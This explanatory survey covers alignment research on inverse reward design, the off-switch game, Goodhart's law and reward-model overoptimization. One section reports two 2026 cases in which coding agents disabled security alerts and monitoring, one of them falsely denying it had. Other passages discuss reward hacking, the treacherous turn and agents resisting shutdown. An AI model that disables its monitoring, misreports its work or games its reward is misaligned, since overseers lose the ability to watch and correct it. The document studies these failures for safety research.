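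Their first proposal, *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describes two flaws in aligning a robot by ordinary inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from behavior. First, a robot that watches someone make coffee could end up wanting coffee for itself. Second, a person who makes coffee as efficiently as possible is a poor teacher, because she never shows the robot where she keeps the spare supplies.

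The proposal models the situation as a two-player game. The person knows a parameter θ that determines the reward, and the robot doesn't. Both receive the same reward, so the person has a reason to teach the robot about θ and the robot has a reason to learn it.

In the paper's example, a paper clip is worth θ to the person and a staple is worth 1 − θ. She makes two items while the robot watches, and then the robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. If θ is 0.49, two staples are worth 1.02 to her and one of each is worth 1. But if she makes two staples, the robot will conclude that she clearly prefers staples and make 90 of them, worth 45.9. If she gives up 0.02 and makes one of each, she sends a clearer message, and the robot will make 50 of each, worth 50.

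Larger games of this kind are hard to solve. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* handled some in which a person and a robot cook together. The person sometimes waits, because picking up an ingredient would mislead the robot about the recipe. The method was still far from working in the real world.

### When a robot leaves its off switch alone

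An agent with a fixed goal, such as fetching coffee, has a reason to resist being switched off, because it can't achieve the goal if it isn't running. In *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues asked when an agent that is unsure of its goal would allow itself to be switched off.

Let U be the value to a person of an action the robot is considering. The robot can act without consulting her, which yields U, or switch itself off, which yields 0. It can also propose the action and wait. She then either allows the action, which yields U, or switches the robot off, which yields 0.

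Suppose the robot thinks U is 4 with probability 3/4 and −8 with probability 1/4. Acting at once is worth 3 − 2 = 1 on average. If the robot waits and the person always chooses correctly, she allows the good action and blocks the bad one, so waiting is worth 3. In general, the robot's incentive to wait is

Δ = E[π(U) · U] − max{E[U], 0},

where π(U) is the probability that she lets it proceed. Here Δ is 3 − 1 = 2. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that Δ is never negative when the person is rational, and that it is positive whenever the robot thinks the action might be good or might be bad.

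This changes if she makes mistakes. Suppose she chooses wrongly with probability e, whatever the stakes. Waiting is then worth 3 − 5e, so the robot defers only if e is below 40 percent. Now suppose the robot becomes 99 percent sure that the action is good. Acting at once is then worth 3.88, so the robot defers only if e is below about 2 percent. The paper gives the example of a car driving an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. The car knows fairly well what it should do and the toddler doesn't, so it would be irresponsible to show the toddler a big red off switch.

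The paper uses a more realistic model, in which people err mostly when little is at stake. If the robot's belief about U is a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², then

Δ = σ² · E[π′(U)] − |μ| · Pr(C).

Here π′(U) measures how much more willing the person becomes to allow an action as its value rises, and C is the event that she overrules the robot's best guess. The second term is what the robot would lose if it were switched off at random. The first term, which shrinks as the robot becomes more certain, has to outweigh the second.

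A robot that grows more certain has less reason to defer, whether or not its beliefs are right. Designers can't solve this by making the robot as unsure as possible, because it wouldn't know which actions are worth proposing. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that this loss of usefulness gets worse as the robot has more actions to choose from.

They also acknowledged that the robot in their game can learn about U only from the person at the switch. If it could learn about U another way, it might do best to disable the switch, learn more, and then decide. A later paper, *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025), reached much the same result about human error. The robot never disables the switch if the person is fully rational, but if the person is less rational, it leaves the switch alone only if it is uncertain.

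### Inverse reward design

Designers usually tell a learning agent what they want by writing a reward function. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) proposed a way for the agent to interpret that function, and compared it to how people interpret ordinary conversation. Someone who hears "some of the apples are red" infers that not all of them are, because a speaker who meant "all" would have said so. A robot can likewise infer why the designer chose a particular reward, given the situations she had in mind when she wrote it.

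The method assumes that the better a proxy is at producing truly good behavior in the *training* environment, the more likely a designer is to write it. It makes no assumption about how well the proxy works elsewhere.

To put this in symbols, let φ(ξ) list how many squares of each terrain a path ξ crosses, and let w list the reward per square of each terrain. The reward for the path is the product w·φ(ξ), in which each count is multiplied by its weight and the results are added. Let w̃ be the weights the designer wrote, w a guess at the ones she really has in mind, and φ̄(w̃) the average counts when a robot optimizes w̃ on the training map. The likelihood is then

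P(w̃ | w) ∝ exp(β w·φ̄(w̃)),

where a larger β means a more skillful designer. Bayes' rule gives the robot's belief about the true weights:

P(w | w̃) ∝ P(w) · exp(β w·φ̄(w̃)) / Z(w), with Z(w) = ∫ exp(β w·φ̄(v)) dv.

P(w) is the robot's prior belief about w. The normalizer Z(w) sums the same quantity over every reward v the designer might have written, so dividing by it compares her choice with the alternatives.

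Suppose Alice's training map has two routes to a target, one across six squares of dirt and the other across four squares of grass. She assigns a reward of −1 to each dirt square and −2 to each grass square. She doesn't think of lava, so its weight is 0. The robot takes the dirt route, as she intended, because its total is −6 and the grass route's is −8. On a new map, the robot can detour over six dirt squares or go straight across two dirt squares and two lava squares. If it takes the written reward literally, it drives into the lava, because that route totals −2 and the detour totals −6.

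Now suppose the robot reasons about what Alice meant. To keep the sums short, assume it knows that dirt is worth −1 and considers two values for grass (−2 and −1) and three for lava (−10, 0 and 10), all equally likely at first. Let β be 1, and suppose Alice could have written only two rewards, one that sends the robot over the dirt and one that sends it over the grass.

Alice wrote the first, and the dirt route is worth −6 under every guess, so the numerator is always e⁻⁶. If grass is really worth −2, then Z is e⁻⁶ + e⁻⁸ and the likelihood is 0.88. If grass is worth −1, the grass route is worth −4, so Z is e⁻⁶ + e⁻⁴ and the likelihood is 0.12. The robot has learned that Alice probably dislikes grass. But no training route crosses lava, so the lava weight doesn't appear in these sums, and all three of its possible values remain equally likely, including the 0 that Alice wrote.

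This uncertainty doesn't help a robot that maximizes its expected reward. The average lava weight is still 0, so it drives into the lava anyway. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore had the robot draw a set of possible weights wᵢ from its belief and choose the path with the best worst case:

ξ* = arg max over ξ of minᵢ wᵢ·φ(ξ).

In the example, the direct route is worth −22, −2 or 18, depending on the lava weight, and the detour is worth −6 in every case. Since −6 is better than −22, the robot takes the detour.

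Worst-case planning is sensitive to which outcome counts as zero, and in early tests, scoring paths relative to the average behavior in training worked best. Taking the worst weight separately at each step also helped. The random sample then has to include a pessimistic guess for each terrain, but no single guess has to be pessimistic about all of them.

Calculating Z exactly also takes too much computation, because each alternative reward v poses its own planning problem. One approximation uses a limited sample of alternatives. Another applies ordinary inverse reinforcement learning as if the robot had watched β demonstrations of the proxy's behavior in training.

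### Lavaland

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the method on small grid maps they called Lavaland. The training map was 70 percent dirt and 30 percent grass. The test map was 5 percent lava, 66.5 percent dirt and 28.5 percent grass. They counted how often the robot's path touched lava.

In the easier tests, the robot received a label for each terrain, including lava. One of these tests imitated reward hacking with two sensors that always agreed in training. On the new map, one sensor read lava as grass and the other read it as the target. A robot that takes its reward literally may head for the lava, like the boat pursuing points that no longer have anything to do with the race. A robot using inverse reward design can't tell which sensor Alice meant to reward, so it goes to the target that both sensors recognize.

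In the harder tests, terrain was *latent*, meaning the robot received only 50 numbers per square, whose distribution depended on the terrain. Alice's reward was 1 for the target, 0.1 for dirt and −0.2 for grass, and nobody had defined a feature for lava. When she fitted the reward directly to the raw numbers, using 1,000 examples of terrain, the method worked nearly as well as with labels. It did considerably worse when she first trained a classifier to sort squares into the three known types. The classifier had to assign lava to one of those types, and on a map with several lava squares, it often mistook at least one for the target.

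The latent tests are more convincing, because a designer who forgets about lava won't build a lava detector either. But none of these experiments involved a human designer, and in the easier tests the researchers drew the written reward at random. They also assumed that the true reward was a weighted sum of the features. If the robot saw terrain only as color values, there might be no weighted sum close to what Alice wants, and the method could not find a reward outside its candidates. The model also assumes that designers make independent random mistakes, but real designers make systematic ones.

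Worst-case planning makes the robot cautious about everything unfamiliar, so it would also avoid what the paper calls "a giant pot of gold". If the strange squares in the example were worth 10 each, the robot would give up 18 points and settle for −6. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expected the robot would eventually have to ask.

*Active Inverse Reward Design* (Mindermann, Shah and colleagues, 2018) proposed questions an agent could ask to learn what its designer wants. In the paper's example, Alice would pay $5 to avoid a layover and $3 to avoid an overnight flight. She adjusts her booking agent until it picks the right flight, a $7 nonstop, without noticing that she never mentioned overnight flights. The agent can't infer her view of them from this choice, because the $7 flight is best whether or not she minds flying overnight. So it offers her two deliberately incomplete rewards, one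 that would choose a $6 overnight flight and one that would choose an $8 daytime flight. She prefers the second, which shows the agent that she wants to avoid overnight flights. In tests with simulated answers, asking a series of small questions like this outperformed plain inverse reward design after as few as five questions.

In *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer*, Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan (2018) had human participants write a separate reward for each training environment, and the program treated each one as evidence about a common true reward. This method took 51.4 percent less time on average than writing one reward for all the environments, and it lost 69.8 percent less reward in new environments. However, participants in the grid-world study were shown the behavior their rewards should produce. That study therefore measured how well people can translate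 a known goal into numbers, which is easier than remembering everything they care about.

### What a contract leaves out

*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) compared designing rewards to writing contracts, a problem that lawyers and economists had studied for decades. An ideal contract would specify what the worker receives for every action in every possible circumstance, but actual contracts always leave gaps. For example, "Deliver 100 pounds of peas on Tuesday for $200" doesn't cover a hurricane that destroys the crop, or peas that arrive rotten. Hadfield-Menell, a computer scientist, and Hadfield, a legal scholar, matched the reasons for gaps in contracts with reasons for gaps in rewards.

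| Why contracts are incomplete | Why rewards are misspecified |
|---|---|
| The parties can't think of every contingency | Designers can't either, which leads to negative side effects |
| Thinking and drafting are expensive | Engineering and design are expensive |
| Some terms are impossible to describe or verify | Some rewards are impossible to implement with known methods |
| The parties plan to renegotiate | Designers plan to revise the reward |
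| A third party will fill gaps in a dispute | A third party will fill gaps |
| The parties behave strategically | Designers withhold information from the agent, or the agent protects its current reward |

In "Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment" (2018), Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Gillian Hadfield concluded that reward misspecification is "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable". On this view, a designer should look for the best incomplete reward, just as an economist looks for the best incomplete contract.

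The most useful economic result comes from Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom, who showed in 1991 that when an employer can measure only some of a worker's tasks, it may be better to weaken the incentives for the measurable ones. If a school pays teachers according to test scores, they will spend more time on test preparation and less on creative problem-solving, so a fixed salary may work better. Similarly, a garage that pays mechanics for each completed repair encourages them to invent repairs.

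Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield applied this to self-driving cars, whose designers can measure speed easily but courtesy poorly. Suppose cutting in front of another car saves ten seconds, the sensors detect one such incident in five, and each detected incident carries a 20-point penalty. The expected penalty is 4 points. If the car earns 1 point for each second saved, cutting in is worth 10 − 4 = 6 points. At 0.3 points per second, it is worth 3 − 4 = −1, so the car waits its turn. The designer gets better driving by rewarding speed less than the measurements would allow.

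The teacher's fixed salary applies less well to learning agents. It works because teachers care somewhat about teaching even without extra pay. An agent with a flat reward has no such motive, so lowering the reward for speed helps only if something else rewards courtesy.

The comparison with economics has other weak points. An employee has her own desires, while a robot's goal can in principle be the same as its designer's, as Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield note. In the usual economic models, the employer also knows every action open to the worker, and the worker is seldom much cleverer than the employer. But the boat's circling was a problem because nobody at OpenAI had thought of it. A model that lists all the actions in advance can't be used to estimate how often designers will be surprised. The specific theorems are therefore less useful here than the general advice to expect gaps.

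### Implied terms

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield drew a different lesson from the law. If a contract pays a mover for each box carried across a room and doesn't mention a vase that later turns up in the way, a human mover still walks around the vase. In their account, she does this because courts and customs add *implied terms* to the written ones. If she breaks the vase, she may have to pay for it or lose her job, and she may feel guilty. The same customs protect her from unreasonable demands, such as having to finish the job after the owner locks her out.

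These terms depend on the circumstances. If the boxes contain medical equipment for trauma patients, nobody will care about the vase, unless it is sacred and the patients believe that breaking it will anger the gods and slow their recovery. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield therefore thought that writing a community's norms into a machine would be as impossible as writing a complete contract.

They conjectured that any robust solution to alignment must draw on norms outside the reward written for a particular task. The machine would need to predict how a community would judge an action in context and give negative weight to actions the community would condemn, much as people feel shame at a real or imagined reprimand. Fines and lost friendships help deter people from such actions, but the paper acknowledges that these penalties are hard to transfer to machines.

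The 2018 paper doesn't describe how to build any of this. It also doesn't say whose norms should apply when communities disagree.

### Behavior that fits any preference

All these proposals infer what people want from what they do, including writing a reward. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argued that behavior alone isn't enough to determine what people want. People make mistakes, so their behavior depends on both a reward function R and a *planner* p, which turns the reward into actions and contains all their biases. An observer sees only the resulting policy, π = p(R), and has to infer both R and p from it.

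Suppose Alice drinks coffee every morning. Perhaps she likes coffee and is fairly good at getting what she likes. But her behavior fits at least three stranger accounts equally well:

- She has no preferences at all and acts by rote.
- She wants exactly what she happens to do at each moment, and does it perfectly.
- She wants the opposite of whatever she does, and makes the worst possible choice every time.

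Any reward function fits Alice's behavior if the planner is odd enough. Watching her for longer doesn't help, because the theorem already assumes that the observer can predict her perfectly. The observer also has no safe policy to follow on her behalf, because for any policy, some reward function that fits her behavior makes that policy at least half as bad as the worst possible mistake.

Scientists usually deal with such problems by preferring the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces an explanation, and showed that preferring the simplest one doesn't help. Putting one minus sign in front of the reward and another in front of the planner in the sensible account of Alice leaves her behavior the same, and in any reasonable programming language it adds almost nothing to the length. The three strange accounts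 are also among the simplest.

They also argued that the sensible account is more complicated than the strange ones because it must describe human biases in detail, such as why irrelevant numbers distort what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. This argument is a conjecture, but the sign-flipping result is enough to show that simplicity alone can't identify the sensible account.

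The same argument applies to inverse reward design. Replacing β with −β and w with −w leaves its likelihood unchanged because the minus signs cancel. The data therefore fit a competent designer with one set of values just as well as a designer with the opposite values who is skilled at writing rewards that are bad by those values. Only the assumption that β is positive rules out the second designer.

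It is reasonable to assume that designers are not perfectly perverse, but people who repeatedly make the same mistake are a more practical concern. If Alice always puts off her dental appointments, a model that treats errors as random noise will infer that she doesn't value her teeth. In the off-switch game, a person who panics at every unfamiliar plan will teach the robot that unfamiliar plans are bad.

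Armstrong and Mindermann called their result "no reason for despair". People often agree when they judge each other's preferences, so they must share some *normative assumptions*, beliefs about what people tend to want and what counts as a mistake. A machine would need some of these too, and it couldn't learn them from observation alone.

Outside norms only partly avoid the problem. A machine can predict which actions a community will condemn without separating what people want from their mistakes, because it only has to predict behavior. But if it avoids only those actions, it has no reason to avoid harms that people will never notice. To cover those harms, it would have to predict what people would say if they knew everything relevant and judged fairly. Nobody can observe such judgments, so the machine again needs assumptions about which human reactions are mistakes.

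### Routine instructions read as permission

In 2018 no machine could infer unstated expectations the way a human mover does. Language models have since learned much about customs and such expectations from human writing. They can explain why a mover should go around a vase, and why an emergency might change that. They therefore have much of the ability to predict how people would judge an action, which is the first half of what Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield asked for. Their conjecture also required the prediction to affect what the machine does.

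In October 2026, OpenAI published two cases involving agents doing routine programming work. According to The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026), an agent running on GPT-6.1 Sol was repairing a testing system on October 3 when it switched off automatic security alerts. Someone had told it earlier not to send messages while it searched the company's chat history, and it treated this as a reason to silence the alerts. In the second case, discovered on October 6, an agent running on GPT-6 Astra was moving a program to a new setup. It removed the program's monitoring to match a reference version, then told the user it hadn't.

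A human contractor would understand that "don't send messages" means "don't bother my colleagues" and doesn't apply to the burglar alarm. The agents may have misread their instructions, but ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reports that both considered whether to preserve the safeguards before they took the instructions as permission to weaken them, so they had evidently considered the implied term. The false denial is also harder to explain as a misreading, though an agent can be wrong about its own work.

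OpenAI suggested that this could be "benign" over-persistence, but said it did not yet have a satisfying explanation. The Korea Times reported that the company had not determined whether the agents were following instructions too zealously or tended to evade monitoring. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *openai shares some alignment problems*, found OpenAI's disclosures about its agents more worrying. He considers a model that gets around restrictions to finish a task in a way that is "obviously not what the user wants" to be the most classic alignment failure of all.

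The two cases can't show how common the problem is, because OpenAI didn't report how often its agents respected unwritten terms. They do show that an agent can know about a safeguard and still disregard it. Either agent could have asked the programmer, as "The Off-Switch Game" recommends when an agent is unsure and has a competent person to consult. ABC News reports that OpenAI is now working to make it harder for its models to disable monitoring, a protection that would hold even when an agent misreads its instructions.

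## Four ways a proxy fails, 2017 and 2018

A designer who can't write down everything she wants can reward something that usually goes along with it. In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart, writing about British monetary policy, warned that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once people put pressure on it "for control purposes". Most people now quote a version by the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

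Neither sentence explains why the regularity collapses. In December 2017 Scott Garrabrant, a researcher at MIRI, proposed at least four mechanisms. In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, three months later, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) gave each mechanism a simple model and subdivided some. Below, G is the goal and M is the measure someone uses in its place.

### Regressional failure

Anyone who selects for a high score on a measure also selects for whatever makes the measure differ from the goal. In the simplest model, M = G + X, where M is the measure, G is the goal and X is random noise. An option with a very high M probably has a high G, but it probably also has a high X. Height helps in basketball, but a coach who recruits the tallest people in the country won't get the best players. Likewise, a developer who trains a hundred models and keeps the one with the best test score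 will usually find that it does somewhat worse in use.

Suppose G and X are independent, and each follows a standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. Then

E[G | M = m] = m · Var(G) / (Var(G) + Var(X)) = m/2.

If the measure is 4, the expected value of the goal is 2, and the other 2 is luck. *How much do you believe your results* works through this case for randomized trials, where the measure is how well a treatment performed in the trial and the goal is how good it really is.

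The option that scores highest on the measure is still the best bet here. Garrabrant's advice was to choose it, expect it to be worse than its score suggests, and look for a measure that follows the goal more closely. A second measure with independent errors will also give a fair estimate of the chosen option, which is why machine-learning researchers set some data aside for testing.

This advice can fail if the noise has heavier tails than a bell curve, so that extreme errors are more common. For example, one reading in a hundred might come from a faulty instrument whose errors have ten times the usual spread.

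| Measured value | Expected goal with normal noise | Expected goal with 1 in 100 readings faulty |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 4 | 2.0 | 1.9 |
| 6 | 3.0 | 0.3 |
| 8 | 4.0 | 0.1 |

A reading of 4 probably comes from a good option with some ordinary luck. A reading of 8 would take an implausible amount of luck, so it almost certainly comes from the faulty instrument and is very weak evidence about the goal. Someone who picks the highest reading will now do much worse than someone who picks a 4.

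Manheim and Garrabrant called regressional failure the most fundamental kind and wrote that "it cannot be avoided". But *Embedded Agency* (2019), an essay on agents that are part of the world they reason about, calls it the "easiest form of Goodhart to beat". Its Bayesian remedy is to estimate the goal from the measure and from what you know about typical goals and noise, then choose the option with the highest estimate.

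In the example with normal noise, this means halving every reading. That removes the disappointment but leaves the ranking unchanged, so the chosen option is no better than before. Sometimes the correction does improve the choice. *Embedded Agency* gives an example in which the goal follows a standard normal distribution and the noise is always +10 or −10, with equal odds. Suppose one option measures 9 and another measures −8. The 9 must be −1 + 10, since a goal of 19 is practically impossible. The −8 must likewise be 2 − 10, so the option with the much lower reading is better.

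So Manheim and Garrabrant are right that an inexact measure will diverge from the goal, but someone who knows what the noise looks like can avoid part of the damage. That condition is hard to meet. *Embedded Agency* notes that the calculation is often intractable, and that it deserves trust only if its assumptions include something close to the truth. *Robustness to fundamental uncertainty in AGI alignment* (2018) similarly treats correction as possible in theory but dependent on certainty. In the table, the correction works only if you already suspect that some instruments are faulty.

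### Extremal failure

A measure can also reach values so high that they occur only in unusual circumstances, where its relationship with the goal no longer holds. MIRI's announcement of the paper gives the example of Robert Wadlow, the tallest person on record at 8 feet 11 inches. A pituitary disorder caused his height. He needed leg braces to walk and would have struggled to play basketball.

Garrabrant's model is a cloud of points in which G and M are correlated, but no point can lie outside a certain circle. Suppose both have a variance of 1, their correlation is 0.8 and the circle has a radius of 5. Moderate selection on M works well, since points with an M of 3 have an average G of about 2.4. But the only possible point with an M of 5 has a G of 0.

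Manheim and Garrabrant described two ways this can happen. In *model insufficiency*, the relationship is the same everywhere, but people have learned too simple a version of it. For example, a straight line may fit a curve well over the range of the data but poorly in the range that selection moves to. In a *change of regime*, the relationship is different in the extreme region, or the measuring device behaves differently there. For example, a wind gauge may read too low in winds stronger than it was built for, so the highest readings come with more damage than anyone would predict from the ordinary ones.

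*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) gives an example from AI. A reward model is a learned predictor of human judgments. If longer answers were always better in its training data, it will keep scoring longer answers higher even after extra length stops helping.

Garrabrant suggested choosing options that score high on the proxy but not extremely high, as a quantilizer does when it picks at random from the top 1 percent. It is hard to know how far to narrow the selection, though. *Embedded Agency* warns that narrowing it may seem to improve performance until a sudden failure, and that weak optimization may give no sign of the problem.

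### Causal failure

Sometimes the measure and the goal are correlated, but changing the measure doesn't change the goal. Garrabrant's example is someone who wants to be taller, notices that good basketball players are tall, and takes up basketball.

In 2017 Garrabrant couldn't think of a good example of this failure from AI. Gao and colleagues later supplied one. If informative answers tend to be both long and good, a reward model may learn to reward length, and a system trained on it will write longer answers that contain no more information.

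Manheim and Garrabrant distinguished cases by where the person intervenes. A teacher who drills students in general test-taking skills acts on a *shared cause* of their scores on two tests. Both scores may rise, but one will predict the other less well. Someone may instead hold constant an *intermediary*, a variable through which the goal affects the measure, so that the measure stops responding to the goal. In *metric manipulation*, the person changes the measure directly, as when a teacher alters the grades.

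This kind of failure doesn't require ignorance. Someone who starts with a perfect map of wind speeds can still make it inaccurate by building so many windmills that the wind slows down.

Garrabrant's remedy was to choose among existing options instead of altering them. For example, a coach avoids the problem by recruiting tall players, but not by putting short players in high heels. When the purpose is to alter things, people can at least check first that the measure causes the goal.

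### Adversarial failure and the cobra effect

The last mechanism involves another agent with its own goal. Once someone selects by a measure, that agent has a reason to make high values of the measure coincide with what it wants. For instance, aspiring professional basketball players may lie about their height. Garrabrant considered this mechanism the main one behind Goodhart's original law.

The agent may act even if the person doing the selecting doesn't pay them. Suppose a recruiter wants jobs for his friends and knows that the manager will hire whoever scores highest on a test. He fills the shortlist with friends who happen to test well, and the manager then hires from among them by score. Manheim and Garrabrant named this pattern after *Campbell's law*, the observation that the more a social indicator matters for decisions, the more people will corrupt it.

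In a *cobra effect*, the reward itself causes the problem. The name comes from a possibly untrue story that British authorities in colonial India offered a reward for dead cobras and people began breeding them. The 2016 cleaning robot that pours bleach down the drain to earn its reward fits this pattern. Manheim and Garrabrant also described a non-causal version, in which the rewarded agent makes regressional or extremal failure worse just by searching harder for high values of the measure, without tampering with anything.

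Garrabrant's AI example was the *treacherous turn*, in which a system that is too weak to take over behaves well because people are judging it by its behavior, then pursues its own goal once it is strong enough.

The suggested remedies are weak, as Garrabrant admitted. Keeping the measure secret may work on employees, but probably not on a system smarter than its designers. He also considered picking a very simple goal, such as reaching Mars as fast as possible, and optimizing it so hard that a plan with an adversary's additions would lose to a faster plan without them. He stressed that this was not a good plan. For example, the fastest rocket would accelerate too hard for its passengers to survive.

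### Is it one list?

*Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"* objected that the adversarial category is much broader than the others, and that it is defined in terms of agents while the others are defined in terms of statistics. This difference makes it hard to show that the categories don't overlap or that they cover everything. The critic later decided that the mixture was probably the best available, but still wanted to subdivide the adversarial category. It includes both executives who inflate their company's earnings to get a bonus and an AI system that seizes control of its own reward, and these may not belong together.

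The same critic argued that regressional failure isn't Goodhart's law, because selecting for height doesn't make it a worse guide to basketball ability. Height was an imperfect guide to begin with, and seven-foot players are still better on average than six-foot ones.

Manheim replied that the 2018 paper had already described the adversarial category as less clear than the others and in need of more work. He had since written a paper concluding that failures among several agents are all really single-agent failures caused by conflicting goals or poor coordination. This seems to grant the critic's main point. If Manheim is right, an adversary is a possible cause of the other three failures rather than a fourth mechanism.

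### Measuring overoptimization

By 2022, OpenAI researchers could measure how a proxy fails as a system optimizes it harder. Human judgments are expensive, so Gao and colleagues used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on its comparisons of pairs of answers. They then optimized a language model's answers for a smaller reward model's score and measured how the large model's "gold" score changed.

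They optimized either by reinforcement learning or by *best-of-n*, which generates n answers and keeps the one with the highest score. To measure how far this moved the answers from the original model's, they used *KL divergence*, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. For best-of-n it equals log n − (n − 1)/n, or about 6 for a thousand answers and 10 for 60,000. If d is the square root of the KL divergence, the gold score followed

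R(d) = d(α − βd) for best-of-n, and

R(d) = d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning.

Both curves rise and then fall. If α were 1 and β were 0.25, for instance, best-of-n would reach its highest gold score of 1 at d = 2 and return to 0 at d = 4, while the small model's score kept rising. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula from data on up to a thousand answers, then tested its predictions on up to 60,000.

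One of the prompts was a riddle: what is full of holes but still holds water? The best of ten answers was "A sponge", with a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. The best of a hundred was a sentence about a tornado, with a proxy score of 0.90 and a gold score of −0.34. (Single questions are noisy, and on this one the gold score later recovered.)

Larger reward models and more data gave better gold scores after optimization. A larger language model gained less from optimization but did not exploit the reward model more. A KL divergence penalty, a common precaution, worked no better than stopping training early, though Gao and colleagues thought this might depend on their settings.

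They linked α partly to regressional failure and β mostly to extremal failure. With normal noise, the expected value of the goal always rises with the measure, so regressional failure of that kind can't explain the decline. But heavier-tailed noise can, as the faulty-instrument table shows, so the curves alone don't prove that extremal failure caused it. Causal failure would have looked much like regressional failure in these experiments.

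The experiments could not show adversarial failure, because the models were too weak to manipulate a reward model deliberately. Gao and colleagues warned that their curves might stop holding once models could do so. *Embedded Agency* had predicted that adversarial failure would tend to appear last, at the highest levels of optimization. The agents that tried to fool a test's scorer in July 2026 are a fair example. The experiments also left out any gap between what people want and the judgments they give, because the gold score was correct by definition.

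### When two rewards never conflict

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, asked whether any proxy is safe however a system optimizes it. They called two reward functions *hackable* if there are two policies, π and π′, such that

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′),

where J₁ and J₂ are the expected returns under the two reward functions. A switch from one policy to the other then looks like an improvement by the proxy and is a loss by the true reward. If no such pair of policies exists, the rewards are *unhackable*.

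Suppose a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and each clean room is worth 1 to the robot's owner. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning both other rooms. A proxy that gives 1 each for the attic and the bedroom and ignores the kitchen is unhackable, as long as the robot either cleans a room or doesn't. It sometimes gives two unequal results the same score, but it never ranks a worse result above a better one.

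That safety disappears if the robot can act at random. A policy that cleans only the attic, with a probability of 90 percent, earns 0.9 on average under both rewards. A policy that always cleans only the kitchen earns 0 from the proxy but is worth 1 to the owner, so the policy that is worse for the owner gets the higher proxy reward.

Skalse and colleagues proved that this holds generally. Suppose the available policies include a region in which the agent can adjust all its action probabilities slightly in any direction. Then two rewards are unhackable only if they rank all the policies identically or one of them is constant. This is because expected return is a weighted sum of how often a policy takes each action in each state, so policies with equal return lie on flat surfaces in the space of these frequencies. Unless the surfaces for the two rewards are parallel, some small step raises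 one return and lowers the other. Considering only policies that are nearly optimal for the proxy doesn't help, because they still include such a region.

With a finite list of policies, a useful unhackable proxy always exists, except in a degenerate case that *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) identified. That paper also extended the impossibility result to agents that plan with an imperfect world model. Such an agent can prefer the worse of two policies even when its reward is correct.

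The theorem supports the view that any simplified reward leaves room for gaming, but it doesn't measure how much harm to expect. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) calls the definition "clearly too restrictive", since in effect only a rescaled copy of the true reward meets it. Skalse and colleagues also acknowledged that it is arguably too strict. A dishwashing reward counts as hackable partly because some policy would solve climate change and leave the dishes dirty, but no robot will find that policy while learning to wash dishes. Skalse and colleagues wrote that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking". They advised limiting optimization or the available policies, and checking what a system has learned before deploying it.

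### How heavy the tails are

Several later papers found that the expected harm depends largely on the tails of the error. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) examined the KL penalty that developers use to keep a language model close to its original behavior. It proved that if the reward's error is heavy-tailed, a model can get an arbitrarily high reward with a negligible penalty while being no more useful than before.

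Suppose a model behaves normally except that once in 100,000 answers it gives one that the reward model wrongly scores at a million. Its average reward rises by 10. The KL divergence is roughly a · log(a/q), where a is the new frequency of such answers and q is their original frequency. With a heavy tail, q might be one in a trillion, which makes the KL divergence less than 0.0002. If the tail shrinks exponentially, so that q is e^(-1,000,000), the KL divergence is about 10, and the penalty works.

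But if the error is light-tailed and independent of the goal, relaxing the penalty makes the model more useful without limit. *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* therefore advises against optimizing too hard if the error is heavy-tailed, but says to "go full speed ahead" if it is light-tailed.

Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models and found that the scores looked mostly light-tailed. This is somewhat reassuring, but optimizing a proxy as hard as possible would still be risky. They doubted that errors are independent of the goal in practice, and the feedback used to train future systems may have heavier tails.

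El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, examined whether the measure and the goal stay correlated among the options with the highest measures. With normal noise, the correlation fades extremely slowly. If the goal is bounded and the noise follows a power law, a common heavy-tailed distribution, the correlation turns negative. With enough selection, the expected value of the goal falls back to what it would be with no selection.

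The correlation turns negative because large power-law errors tend to overshoot the cutoff. Suppose errors above any given level average one and a half times that level, and only options measuring at least 10 pass. Options with a goal value of 0 need an error of at least 10, so those that pass measure 15 on average. Options with a goal value of 1 need an error of at least 9, so those that pass measure 1 + 13.5 = 14.5 on average. Among the options that pass, the worse ones therefore have higher measures on average.

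El-Mhamdi and Hoang used such cases to derive a rough limit on how selective anyone should be. Selecting less than about the top half may do harm if the overall correlation is 0.9, and selecting less than the top 14 percent may do harm if it is 0.99. Selecting the top 1 percent safely would require a correlation of 0.99995.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang also simulated a system that recommends content, using a measure that underestimates how strongly past recommendations shape what the user wants. Across 100,000 versions of the system, the measure and the goal had a correlation of 0.8. The version with the highest score on the measure, 61,099, scored only 986 on the goal, while the best version on the goal scored 56,539. They did not consider this toy case compelling evidence about real systems, but it does show that the version that scores highest on a measure can do badly on the goal even when the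 two correlate well overall.

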